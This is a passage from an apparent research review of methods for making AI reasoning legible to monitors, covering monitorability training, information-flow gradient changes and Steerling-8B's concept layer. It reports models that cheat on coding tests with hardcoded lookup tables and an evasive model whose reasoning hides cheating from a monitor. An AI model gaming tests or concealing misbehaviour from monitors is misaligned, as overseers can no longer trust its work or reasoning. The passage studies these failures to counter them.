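Training concentrates on the less informative chains. A second term limits how far the model's outputs can change for a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving old words new private meanings. The method uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

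The researchers applied this to their evasive programming model. Because informative reasoning is often longer, they also trained a version rewarded only for length.

| Model | Cheated | Solved the problem properly | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms | Average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 tokens |
| After monitorability training | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 tokens |
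| After the length reward | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 tokens |

Length explains little of the improvement in detection. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating, but the model cheated much less. Most of the gain in proper solutions came from the model writing different reasoning. Given that reasoning, even the evasive version would have written correct code.

In another test, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, then applied their method. On hard science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability, measured by legibility and coverage, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 23.6%. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict on three safety benchmarks, even though the reasoning became shorter.

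The evidence that the reasoning became more faithful is less consistent. After training, cutting the reasoning short affected the output more in the programming test, but not on the safety benchmarks. The researchers say further work is needed to test whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate evasion.

### Changing what the model learns from

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want information to pass from the prompt to the reasoning and then to the answer, not straight from the prompt to the answer. They tested four changes to the step that updates the model's parameters:

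- **Update mask:** the answer can't use attention to read the prompt directly during the update.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer can read the prompt, but the update doesn't strengthen that direct connection.
- **CoT gradient:** only positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the parameter changes.
- **FACT:** the method disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it directly works less well.

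In one experiment, small models repaired code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. With every method, they learned to pass nearly all of these tests but passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. Many solutions were lookup tables of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed this trick and usually described a real search for bugs. The gradient mask didn't help. With the other three methods, the models still cheated but often wrote out the lookup table in their reasoning, where a monitor could see it.

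They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints during testing. The model followed the hints about as often after CoT gradient as after ordinary training. When the model trained with CoT gradient followed a hint, its reasoning at least implicitly reflected the hint about 90% of the time. With ordinary training, this share fell as training went on. Accuracy without hints was about the same for both methods.

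Neither study included a diffusion model, and adapting the methods would take some work. Anwar and colleagues' method requires the probability of an output given the reasoning. For a one-token answer, a masked diffusion model can supply this directly through its prediction at a single masked position, but longer answers require an approximation. Rewarding finished reasoning for predicting the answer could also favour reasoning that the model wrote to fit an answer it had already committed to.

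The methods from Jia and colleagues depend on the reasoning coming before the answer. On a diffusion canvas, the reasoning tokens can also attend to the answer, so blocking the direct path from the prompt to the answer wouldn't establish which came first. Developers would probably also have to make the sampler delay the answer, or reward the model for changing its answer when its reasoning changes.

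### Routing predictions through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues built readable parts into Steerling-8B from the start of training. The model is a diffusion model that generates blocks of text in order and fills in the tokens within each block in parallel. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, then used a trained annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts.

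During training, the model learns to predict these labels as well as the missing text. A layer near the output represents each concept as a direction, and the model adds up the active ones before scoring the possible tokens. The score for a token y is then an exact sum:

score(y) = Σ (strength of concept k × how strongly concept k favours y) + contributions without a name

In the pens example, such a sum might show that a concept like "subtraction" raised the score of "7" at the last position. A user can also strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the output changes. The unnamed part is necessary because no fixed list of concepts covers everything in a text, but it could contain reasoning that the named concepts miss.

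Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models over a thousandfold range of training compute to separate the effect of diffusion from that of the concept layer. Two families were autoregressive and two used diffusion, and one of each pair had the concept layer. For both kinds of model, the layer slightly reduced performance, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Larger models of both kinds also did better on the measures of interpretability, predicting the concept labels more accurately and relying more on the named concepts.

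The named concepts therefore don't depend on diffusion. Diffusion adds the ability, described earlier, to test the influence of the prompt by masking parts of it.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That makes the approach practical for models of this size, but the scaling tests didn't measure whether monitors could detect misbehaviour or follow an argument. The annotator labels whole chunks of text, so a concept may identify the subject of a passage without showing how the model got from one step to the next.

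Later reinforcement learning might change what the concepts mean, even though the exact sum would still hold because it is part of the network's design. If developers rewarded only the answers and stopped training on the labels, the model could start using the "subtraction" direction for something else, and the display would still show it as subtraction.
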